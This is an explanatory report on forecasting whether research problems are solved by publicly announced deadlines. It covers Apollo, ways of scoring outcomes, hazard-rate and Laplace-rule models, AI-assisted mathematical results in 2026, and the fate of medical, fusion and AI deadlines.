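# Forecasting whether hard research problems are solved by a publicly announced deadline

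## What a public research deadline is and how its outcome is scored

A public research deadline is a date by which the people responsible for a project have publicly said they will solve a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. Governments, laboratories and companies have announced such dates in medicine, physics, genomics, computing and artificial intelligence. Some met the date, while others moved it, stopped talking about it, or declared success with a result that bore little resemblance to the original promise. An outsider deciding how much weight to put on the next such date would start by counting how earlier ones turned out, which requires rules for scoring each outcome.

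The American Moon landing is the easiest case to score. On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" "before this decade is out". The United States then had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, as NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* recounts. The crew of Apollo 11 took off on 16 July 1969 and returned to Earth on 24 July, according to NASA's *Apollo 11*. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* dates the achievement to 20 July, when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface. Kennedy's wording also required a safe return, which came four days later. Both dates meet the deadline, because more than five months of the decade were left.

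Anyone could check whether Kennedy's goal had been met, because he named a visible event and a date. Two NASA officials signed the official objective for the flight in June 1969, and NASA's *50 Years Ago* reproduces it: "Perform a manned lunar landing and return." A written test that decides whether a goal was met or a forecast came true is called a resolution criterion. This objective matched the goal Kennedy had set in 1961. NASA judged its own work, so this report calls the goal self-graded, but the television equipment aboard the recovery ship left NASA little room to be generous to itself. The only ambiguous word was "decade", which some people end with 1969 and others with 1970, but this didn't affect the outcome because the crew returned before the end of 1969.

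Kennedy's speech also included three space goals that nobody can score, because he set no date for them. He asked for money to speed up work on a nuclear rocket, communications satellites and a worldwide system of weather satellites, the last "at the earliest possible time".

The outcome was clear, but the deadline was hard to meet. George Mueller, who took over NASA's human spaceflight programme in 1963, worked out that September that at the current pace the first landing might not come until 1971, as NASA recounts. He kept the date by having engineers test all the rocket stages together in one flight instead of adding them one flight at a time. The following spring, NASA's administrator, James Webb, told Congress only that a landing within the decade was possible if everything went well, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. A fire on the launch pad in January 1967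 killed three astronauts and set the schedule back by more than a year. The lunar module, the landing craft, was not ready until the summer of 1969. NASA had two more attempts planned, for September and December. Nobody moved the public date or weakened the goal during these years. Kennedy twice proposed going to the Moon jointly with the Soviet Union, which would have left people arguing over whether the landing counted, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up neither offer.

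### How much of Apollo was research

Apollo barely meets the definition above. The political scientist John Logsdon relates in *Project Apollo* that a NASA working group under George Low concluded in February 1961, three months before Kennedy's speech, that a safe flight to the Moon needed "no invention or breakthrough". Logsdon had argued earlier, in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (1970), that Kennedy could expect a reliable answer when he asked whether the landing was feasible, because it was an engineering problem in which the principles were established and the work lay in applying them.

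NASA still had important gaps in its knowledge. *Project Apollo* (Seamans, 2005), written by NASA's general manager at the time, reports that Low's group wanted faster studies of how weightlessness and radiation affect the body. When Kennedy spoke, NASA had not decided whether to fly straight to the Moon or have spacecraft meet and dock on the way, and it had no experience with the liquid hydrogen that would fuel the upper stages of its Moon rocket. The lunar module's designers ran into technical problems that NASA judged no amount of extra money would have solved sooner. A forecaster in 1961 therefore had some unknowns to consider, but they lay within a design whose physics everyone trusted.

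This limits what can be learned from Apollo about other deadlines. Logsdon concluded that a country should take on a challenging objective with a specific timetable only when it can establish, at the time of the decision, that the objective is achievable. Sol Spiegelman, a Columbia University cancer researcher quoted in Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push*, made the same point about the American cancer drive of 1971, likening it to attempting a Moon landing without Newton's laws of gravity. Apollo is good evidence that a rich government can finish a very large engineering job on time, but weak evidence about deadlines for problems that can't be solved without a new idea.

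### Deadlines, forecasts, roadmaps and stretch goals

People routinely mistake one kind of date for another. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, from a business forecasting textbook, says that companies confuse forecasts, goals and plans. A forecast predicts the future as accurately as possible, a goal is what one would like to happen, and a plan is the actions meant to make the forecast match the goal. For research dates, it helps to divide goals further by how likely the person setting the date thinks the work is to be finished in time. This gives four kinds of date, and Apollo had all of them.

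Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon was the end of the decade. A deadline is a commitment in that those who set it accept that missing it will count against them. Kennedy called his a "firm commitment" and asked for $531 million in the first year and an estimated seven to nine billion more over the next five. Congress agreed, and this increase, together with an earlier one, raised NASA's budget by 89% over the previous year, according to Logsdon.

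A roadmap is a sequence of dated steps. Seamans reproduces one that Low's group drew up. It scheduled one man in Earth orbit for 1961, three men on long flights in Earth orbit for 1965, and a flight around the Moon for 1967. The landing would follow in 1968 or 1969 if spacecraft could meet in orbit, or in 1970 or 1971 if NASA had to build a single, much bigger rocket and fly direct. A delay in one step is evidence about the later steps, but it doesn't yet mean that anyone has broken a promise.

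The stretch goal was late 1967. A stretch goal is a date that its setter expects to miss fairly often but sets anyway to keep people working hard. Webb told Kennedy in an October 1962 letter that the agency sets a date that is difficult but not impossible and schedules the work against it, and that such dates "cannot be viewed as certain forecasts" (NASA, 1962).

The same letter contained two forecasts. A forecast is a belief about what will happen, ideally with a probability, and it doesn't commit anyone to anything. Webb put the chance of meeting target dates set that far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty" and called the odds of a landing within the decade "excellent". He was right to separate the two, since NASA missed the 1967 target by more than a year and a half but met the end-of-decade deadline.

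Seamans recalls that the draft of Kennedy's speech gave 1967 as the date of the Moon landing, and that Webb asked the White House to change it. The later date gave NASA two more years to deal with problems, according to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*. Had the draft stood, the same rockets and crew would have landed about nineteen months late, and the outcome could easily have been recorded as a failure. The score of a deadline therefore depends on the choice of date as well as the quality of the work, and a cautious setter can look better than a more capable but bolder one.

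Outsiders rarely get to read a letter like Webb's. They see a date in a speech or a press release and have to work out which kind it is, unless a probability was published with it. A company that gives itself even odds is telling everyone to expect it to miss half of such dates, so a forecaster should not group them with firm commitments. Each date is still scored as met or missed, as usual.

### The six outcomes

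| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Met as stated | Researchers reached the goal by the date, in the sense of the original announcement |
| Met as reworded | The setters declared success by the date, but under a definition easier than the original or fixed later |
| Re-timed | The setters kept the goal and moved its date |
| Dropped | The setters withdrew the goal, or stopped pursuing or mentioning it, without reaching it |
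| Missed | The date passed with the goal unreached, and the setters had neither moved the date nor given up the goal |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead |

Once the first date has passed, missed, re-timed and dropped goals have all failed to meet it. The separate labels are worth keeping because they record how the setters responded. If researchers still reach a re-timed goal by its first date, it counts as "met as stated".

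The distinction between "met as stated" and "met as reworded" causes the most trouble. In an invented example, an institute announces in 2030 that by the end of 2035 it will be able to predict large earthquakes in Chile, naming the day and the province at least 24 hours ahead. In 2034 it publishes an evaluation plan that counts a prediction as successful if the institute had raised its monthly risk level for the region before the earthquake, and the project as successful if that happens for six earthquakes in ten. Ten large earthquakes strike in 2035. The institute had raised the monthly risk level before seven of them but had named the day and the province for only one. The project passes under the 2034 plan but fails under the original announcement, so its outcome is scored as "met as reworded".

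Someone who made plans in 2030 based on the announcement was counting on a day's notice and did not get it, even if nobody lied. The 2034 plan may be more sensible science, and a monthly warning may save lives.

Suppose the institute had said in 2030 only that it would "solve earthquake prediction". There would then be no original test to compare with the later one. The outcome would still be scored as "met as reworded", because the institute chose its test when it could already see which tests it would pass. NASA also wrote its one-line objective late, a few weeks before the flight, but that did not matter because Kennedy had already fixed what had to be achieved.

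### Counting the outcomes

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new goal that a forecaster would want to learn from them. The base rate of an outcome is the share of those cases that had it. In an invented example, a reference class contains twenty goals, each announced with a date five years off. Five are not yet due. Of the other fifteen, the setters met four as stated, met two in reworded form, moved the dates of three, dropped four and missed two. Among the goals already due, the base rate of being met as stated is therefore 4 in 15, or 27%.

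It takes very little to get a different number out of the same twenty goals.

| Way of counting | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Met as stated, among goals that have come due | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| Goals not yet due counted as failures | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Dropped goals left out | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Dropped goals left out, reworded ones counted as successes | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| The same, with re-timed goals left out as "still running" | 6 of 8 | 75% |

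Few people would count in the last way on purpose, but it happens when someone draws up the list from memory or from press releases. People remember Apollo because it worked, and organisations announce their successes but seldom announce that they have stopped trying. Such a list also hides much of the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects did. The remedy is to collect every goal announced in a given field and period, and only then look up what became of each.

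The 20% figure comes from the opposite error. Statisticians call a case censored when they stop watching before the outcome has had time to occur. A goal with a date still ahead is censored in this sense because it has neither failed nor succeeded yet. Leaving such goals out of the rate is reasonable, but if researchers reach one of the five early, counting that success immediately while leaving out the other four pushes the rate upward. A goal should enter the rate when its date arrives, whether or not researchers have reached it by then.

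A hazard rate uses the partial information in censored cases. It is the chance, per unit of time, that someone solves a problem that is still open. The estimate is the number of solutions divided by the total years that all the problems stood open. If the four goals met as stated took four years each, they account for 16 years. The other eleven that have come due stood open for the full five years, which adds 55, and the five not yet due have been open for 9 years between them. That gives four solutions in 80 years, or 5% a year. The estimate includes the 9 years from the goals not yet due without requiring a guess about how they will end.

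If an unsolved problem has a steady 5% chance of being solved each year, the chance of a solution within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Half of a large set of such problems would be solved after about 13.5 years, the half-life.

The assumption of a steady rate fits Apollo badly. There was no chance of a landing in 1962, because neither the rocket nor the lunar module existed. The chance was high in 1969, when both had been built and three attempts were scheduled. A steady rate suits a problem that a good idea might solve in any year. When a project must complete a known series of steps, a forecaster learns more from how many are done.

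## How long hard problems take when no date is set

Mathematics has the best records of how long hard problems stay open when no deadline is set. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but can't yet prove, and the time it stayed open can be calculated from the years it was published and then proved or refuted. The solution usually depends on a new idea, so a reasonable first assumption is a steady hazard rate, meaning that a problem still open has the same chance of being solved each year.

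### The constant-hazard model

Let h be the hazard rate per year. Divide a period of t years into n short stretches. The problem stays open through each stretch with probability 1 − ht/n, and through all of them with probability (1 − ht/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−ht), so:

P(solved within t years) = 1 − exp(−ht)

Setting this to one half gives the half-life, ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 / h. The mean wait is 1 / h, which is longer than the half-life because a few problems stay open for a very long time and pull the average up.

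In this model, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be settled next year as one published yesterday. That is probably wrong for real problems. A century of failed attempts suggests that a problem is unusually hard, which should lower its chance, but there are now more mathematicians and they have better tools, which should raise it.

### Two estimates from Wikipedia's conjectures

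In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one. It updated the list in 2020, and Bergal (2020) reported the result in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*.

Many of the conjectures were still open, so the group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way to draw a survival curve from incomplete cases. Here the curve shows the share of problems still unsolved at each age. Suppose mathematicians solve one of ten conjectures when it is 20 years old, and the curve drops to 9/10. Two others are still open but only 40 years old today, so nobody knows whether they will still be open at 50. If mathematicians solve another conjecture when it is 50, it is one of only seven known to have been open until that age, and the curve drops to 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.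 Leaving out the two young conjectures would have given 75%, and assuming that they survive past 50 would have given 80%.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely. The fit excluded the last point, at 750 years, because its value was zero, which the spreadsheet function couldn't handle.

Bergal warns that the list may be biased. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the waits look too short. Especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would make the waits look too long for research problems in general. Very recent solutions may also be easier to remember. The last hundred years of the curve are based on few data points.

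The bias towards hard problems among famous conjectures is probably large. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website listing problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before AI had solved any of them on its own, 111 problems went from open to solved on the site, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. About 700 were open in January 2026. If about as many were open during the earlier period, the rate was nearly 10% a year, more than ten times what AI Impacts found for famous conjectures. The true rate is lower, because some of the 111 were rediscovered old solutions.

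In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) tried to measure how long conjectures take to prove. They were responding to a *New Scientist* forecast about P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The magazine's writers had put the chance of an answer by 2024 at roughly 50%, based on how long 18 solved problems took. They left out every problem that was still open.

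Hisano and Sornette took 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had solved 60 by January 2012. They simulated catalogues of conjectures using four patterns of waiting times and compared these with the real one. A constant rate of 0.01 a year fitted slightly better than the other patterns, but the differences weren't significant. They concluded that they could not reject this rate, which does not establish that it is correct.

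They had two main reasons for doubt. The number of new conjectures had been growing by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population. This growth hides the true pattern, because most conjectures are then too young to have taken long to solve. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades, before becoming famous.

The two estimates are easy to confuse because Bergal rounds the half-life to "about 100 years" and Hisano and Sornette give an average wait of 100 years. In the same units, they differ by a factor of about 1.7.

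| | Bergal | Hisano and Sornette |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per year | 0.59% | 1% |
| Half-life | 117 years | 69 years |
| Mean wait | 169 years | 100 years |
| Chance of a solution within 4 years | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Within 10 years | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Within 50 years | 26% | 39% |

For a four-year forecast the disagreement hardly matters, since either rate makes a solution very unlikely.

Hisano and Sornette also gave a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, which looks far too high for a constant rate of 1% a year. At that rate, 41% is the chance that a problem is solved within 53 years of being posed, and P versus NP dates from 1971. But by 2012 it had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so the chance of a solution in the remaining twelve was only 11%. A forecast for a problem that is still open should apply the formula only to the years from now until the deadline.

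### When nobody has solved a comparable problem

Both estimates require solved cases to count. For something nobody has done, the observed rate is zero, but a forecast of zero would be absurd. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. After S successes in N trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1) / (N + 2), as if one extra success and one extra failure had come before the first trial.

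Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 researchers had tried for 64 years without success. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%, leaving a 20% chance of success by then.

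Davidson thought this was too high. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of success, so a forecaster using it in 1956 would have given even odds of success in the first year. Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a "first-trial probability" chosen by looking at broadly similar efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some outside knowledge but no detailed view of how the work is going.

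If the chance of success in the first year is 1/X, then after n years of failure the simplest version gives a chance of 1/(X + n) for the next year. Davidson's central value for X was 300. With that value, the chance of success within 16 years after 64 years of failure is 1 − 363/379, or 4%, a fifth of what Laplace's rule gave.

The starting guess matters even more for a young problem, because a short record of failure is too little evidence to correct a bad guess. If researchers have worked on a problem for ten years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 27% chance (1 − 11/15) that they will solve it in the next four. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 3.5%, and 1/300 gives 1.3%.

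Another flaw in Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on how the record is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with an invented region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten one-year trials gives 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula gives the same answer whatever the unit of time. After T years without success, it puts the chance of none in the next t years at 1 / (1 + t/T). For the ten-year-old research problem, this gives a 29% chance of a solution within four years, which is still optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

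Davidson also counted trials by the amount of work instead of by calendar years. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researchers' working years and to 15% when he counted computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. His overall estimate, a weighted average of several versions, was 8%. In mathematics too, a steady rate per unit of work becomes a rising rate per year when the amount of work grows.

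### The constant rate in 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled a series of conjectures that had been open for decades.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's model Astra then refuted Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about mathematical descriptions of symmetry that SiliconANGLE (2026) dates to 1980. In September OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A month later OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

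The most famous result came from a rival company, Anthropic. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026).

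| Problem | Posed | Settled | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 20 May 2026 | 80 years |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1980 | 1 August 2026 | 46 years |
| Navier–Stokes, as a prize problem | 2000 | 8 September 2026 | 26 years |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October 2026 | 24 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November 2026 | 167 years |
| VP ≠ VNP | late 1970s | 23 November 2026 | about 47 years |

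These ages don't show that the rate has changed. Some very old problems would be solved even if the yearly chance of a solution were constant, and it is easy to pick six successes once the year is nearly over. A fair test needs a list of problems fixed in advance.

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That is about 0.6% per problem per year, almost exactly AI Impacts' rate. AI then settled two of the remaining six, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, in less than a year. If each of the six had an independent 1% chance per year, the chance of two or more being settled in a given year would be about 1 in 700. At AI Impacts' rate, it would be about 1 in 2,000.

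The rate at which these problems are solved almost certainly rose in 2026, but by how much is much less clear. The six problems were open for a combined 5.3 years between January and early December, and two were solved in that time, which suggests a rate of 38% a year, about 60 times the old one. With only two solutions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 137% a year (a hazard rate can exceed 100% because it is not a probability). At those rates, the chance of solving a given problem within four years ranges from 17% to more than 99%.

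Success rates are lower on larger lists of problems. Quanta Magazine reports that in January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 open Erdős problems and solved four, or 0.6%. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353, or 2.5%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of those attempted. The lists differ in difficulty, so the rise from 0.6% to 6% doesn't only reflect better models.

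Mathematicians would take six to ten years to solve 6% of a list at the historical rates for famous conjectures, but less than eight months at the rough rate for the Erdős problems before AI. How impressive the October release looks therefore depends on which past problems the 4,000 most resemble. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro service, so the company could repeat the exercise with each new model.

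The failures on these lists are as informative as the successes, but companies don't always report them. After OpenAI announced its August results, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

One model's failure is also weak evidence about how the next model will do. In August Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic announced that the attempt had raised the share of the relevant points proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October OpenAI's model ruled out exceptions in a quarter of the region where they were still possible. The full proof came six weeks later. Progress here looks more like a series of jumps than a steady rate, with each jump making a new set of problems solvable.

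Forecasters had expected some of this but underestimated it. According to Williams, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. If each of the five problems then open had a 1% chance of being solved per year, the chance of at least one solution in a full year would be only about 5%. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

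### How a jump changes the forecast

If the hazard rate h rises by a factor of k, the chance of a solution within t years becomes 1 − exp(−kht). The table shows how this changes a four-year forecast.

| Increase in the rate | Starting from 0.59% a year | Starting from 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 18% |
| 10 times | 21% | 33% |
| 50 times | 69% | 86% |

The chance of solving a problem by the deadline at first rises almost in proportion to the solution rate, then levels off because it can't exceed 100%. A four-year goal needs a rate 17 to 29 times the historical rates to have an even chance.

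The timing of the jump also matters. When the rate changes partway through, the forecaster adds up the hazard for each period before applying the formula. If the rate is 1% a year for two years and 10% for the next two, the total hazard is 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, and the chance of a solution is 20%. If the jump had come at the start, the chance would have been 33%. A laboratory that expects better AI tools to solve its problem should therefore say when it expects to have them.

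### Problems without a proof checker

The 2026 results came from mathematics, which has an unusual advantage in that a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Williams reports that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several checking programs. When OpenAI released its October results, hardly any human had understood the proofs, according to Aaronson, but those with Lean certificates could still be trusted.

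AI can make progress without such a program. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs, but Ryu checked each one by hand, kept the correct parts and fed them back in. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In the Navier–Stokes case, the agents found the proof before another model translated it into Lean. Leech and colleagues report that 58% of the October results came without a complete Lean certificate. Within days, OpenAI had to withdraw three of the release's proofs and repair fourteen.

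In all these cases, someone could tell a right answer from a wrong one fairly quickly. That is often impossible in biology, where the test is an experiment on living things. Suppose a new drug takes two years of design and six years of trials. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from 8 years to 6.2. AI might also pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, but it can't make patients respond sooner.

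Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend, is also difficult because there is no agreed formal statement of what solving it would mean. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. An expert can do this easily for OpenAI's October result on the Riemann zeta function, whose formal statement is nine lines long. If a model produced a long argument that some AI system is safe, researchers would have to read it, judge whether its assumptions hold in the real world, and worry about mistakes that appear only after the system is in use. Bloom already complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read, though a mistake in one of those does little harm compared with a mistake in a safety argument.

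Some alignment research may still benefit. Researchers can state parts of it as theorems, and the jump in mathematics should carry over fairly directly to those parts. Experiments on AI models are also much faster than clinical trials. Williams leaves open whether the ability that solved the Riemann hypothesis extends far beyond mathematics and coding. The 2026 results can't settle that because nearly all of them come from mathematics and closely related fields.

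A forecaster can include this doubt in the calculation. If a problem has a historical rate of 1% a year, and there is a 30% chance that a tenfold jump applies to it, the chance of a solution within four years is 0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 3.9%, or about 13%. This falls to 7% if the chance that the jump applies is 10%, and rises to 24% if it is 70%. The chance assigned to the jump changes the forecast far more than the choice between AI Impacts' rate and Hisano and Sornette's.

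## What happened to well-known research deadlines

The table below lists cases in which a named person or organization announced a deadline for solving a problem that nobody then knew how to solve. The last row adds a forecast by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell for comparison.

Two entries don't fit the rule exactly. Campaigners proposed the 1976 date for curing cancer before Congress took it up, and DARPA, the research agency of the US military, set its deadline for robots that other people would build.

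| Announcement | Original wording or goal | Date | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer campaigners and US Congress, 1969–70 | "conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday" | July 1976 | Missed | 50 years so far |
| US health secretary, 1984 | AIDS vaccine "ready for testing in approximately two years" | April 1986 | Missed | 7 to 16 months |
| President Clinton, 1997 | "developing an AIDS vaccine within the next decade" | May 2007 | Missed | 19 years so far |
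| US National Cancer Institute, 2003 | "eliminate suffering and death due to cancer" | 2015 | Dropped | |
| US government, 2012 | "prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease" | 2025 | Missed | 11 months so far |
| National Ignition Facility, 2006 | Fusion ignition | September 2012 | Missed | 10 years |
| IBM, 2025 | Wide agreement that quantum computers have outdone ordinary ones | End of 2026 | Not yet due | |
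| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981 | Computers that reason, converse and translate | 1992 | Met as reworded | |
| DARPA desert race, 2003 | A driverless vehicle finishes a desert course within ten hours | March 2004 | Missed | 19 months |
| Henry Markram, 2009 | Build a human brain: "we can do it in 10 years" | July 2019 | Dropped | |
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58 | A computer is world chess champion "within ten years" | 1967–68 | Forecast, not counted | 29 years |

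### Medicine

On 9 December 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a group around the philanthropist Mary Lasker, ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* that read "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The committee asked why the country shouldn't try to do so in time for the bicentennial. In 1970, Congress passed a resolution calling for a national crusade to cure cancer by 1976.

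President Nixon was more careful. In his State of the Union address in January 1971, he asked for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon, but he gave no date. The National Cancer Act, which he signed that December, did not include one either, so the date came from people who would not have to do the research. More than 370,000 Americans died of cancer in 1976. The age-adjusted death rate kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third over three decades, partly because people smoked less.

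In 1969, biologists did not know what turns a cell cancerous. In March 1976, four months before the bicentennial deadline for a cure, a group including Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus published evidence that normal cells carry a close relative of a viral gene that causes cancer in chickens. This was one of the founding discoveries of modern cancer genetics.

At a press conference on 23 April 1984, Margaret Heckler, the US secretary of health, announced that government scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People often misquote this as a promise of a vaccine within two years, which would make it one of the worst misses on record. Testing began only moderately late. The French immunologist Daniel Zagury started injecting volunteers, himself included, with an experimental vaccine in late 1986, about seven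 months after the two years were up, which a generous judge might still accept as "about two years". US regulators approved the first American trial in August 1987.

On 18 May 1997, in a speech at Morgan State University that invoked Kennedy's Moon deadline, President Clinton set a ten-year goal of developing an effective HIV vaccine. Biologists already knew how to make candidate vaccines for many viruses, but making one that worked was a very different problem. Clinton warned that there were no guarantees, and announced a vaccine research centre at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The deadline passed in May 2007 without an effective vaccine. Four months later, Merck stopped a large trial of its candidate, which had failed to protect people and may have made some of them easier to infect. The best result since, from a trial in Thailand that reported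 in 2009, was a 31% reduction in infections, which was too small for a licence.

Most people who catch measles or polio recover and become immune, so vaccine designers know the body can defeat these viruses and try to imitate how it does so. Almost nobody clears HIV on their own, so in 1997 researchers had no example of the immunity they were trying to produce.

The National Cancer Institute's goal for 2015 is the hardest of the medical ones to defend. Its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced it in February 2003 as a "challenge goal". He explained that patients would live with cancer as a manageable illness, though the disease itself would still exist. Even that was an enormous claim, since about 550,000 Americans were dying of cancer every year. Von Eschenbach left to run the Food and Drug Administration, his successors stopped talking about the date, and in 2015 cancer killed about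 596,000 Americans. The age-adjusted death rate had fallen by about a sixth since 2003, and a promise of that decline would have been a respectable forecast.

The US national plan of May 2012 made preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025 its first goal. Over the next dozen years, Congress raised annual spending on dementia research roughly eightfold, to nearly $4 billion. Two drugs won full approval, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, but they only slow the disease. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug declined 27% less over 18 months than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice that difference.

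The plan never defined "effectively treat", so an official could claim that half of the goal was met. The other half, prevention, was clearly missed, because no drug has been shown to prevent the disease. In October 2024 President Biden signed a renewal of the law behind the plan, extending it from the end of 2025 to 2035. The renewal continues the planning but does not set a 2035 deadline for a treatment, so the table lists the goal as missed rather than re-timed.

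### Fusion

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. In 1997, a National Research Council panel defined ignition as fusion that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. A campaign to achieve ignition began in 2006, with a deadline of 30 September 2012.

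The best shots of the laser fusion campaign released less than 1% of the laser energy as fusion. Real capsules did not implode as evenly as simulated ones, and material from the shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The problem had looked similar to Apollo because physicists understood fusion, hydrogen bombs had shown that compressed fuel burns, and the laboratory's computer models predicted success. The government had spent about $3.5 billion on the building and its lasers.

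By the summer of 2012, there was good evidence against ignition by the deadline. In July, reviewers for the Department of Energy judged the chance of ignition before the end of the year to be extremely low. In December, the department told Congress that it was too early to say whether the facility could ever ignite a capsule, and did not set another date.

On 8 August 2021, a shot at Livermore produced about 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. This was ignition by some physicists' definitions, which require the fuel to heat itself faster than it loses heat, and the laboratory's researchers later published a paper arguing as much. Livermore could have declared success then, but to its credit it kept the 1997 test as its official standard. It continued for another sixteen months, until 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules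 of fusion energy. Because outsiders had written the test long before anyone knew which definitions would be convenient, the laboratory avoided an argument about whether it had really succeeded.

### Thinking machines, robots and simulated brains

In a talk in November 1957, published the following January, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found valuable. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs. They had reason to be confident because they had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. But they were describing where they thought the field was going, and had not been asked to build a chess champion by 1967.

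IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so the wait was about four times as long as predicted. The theorem is harder to date because it depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s, but a strict reader might not count any result before those of 2026. Whether the prediction about music has come true depends on which critics one asks. The two scholars knew the field very well, but only one of their four predictions can be scored without relying on someone's judgment.

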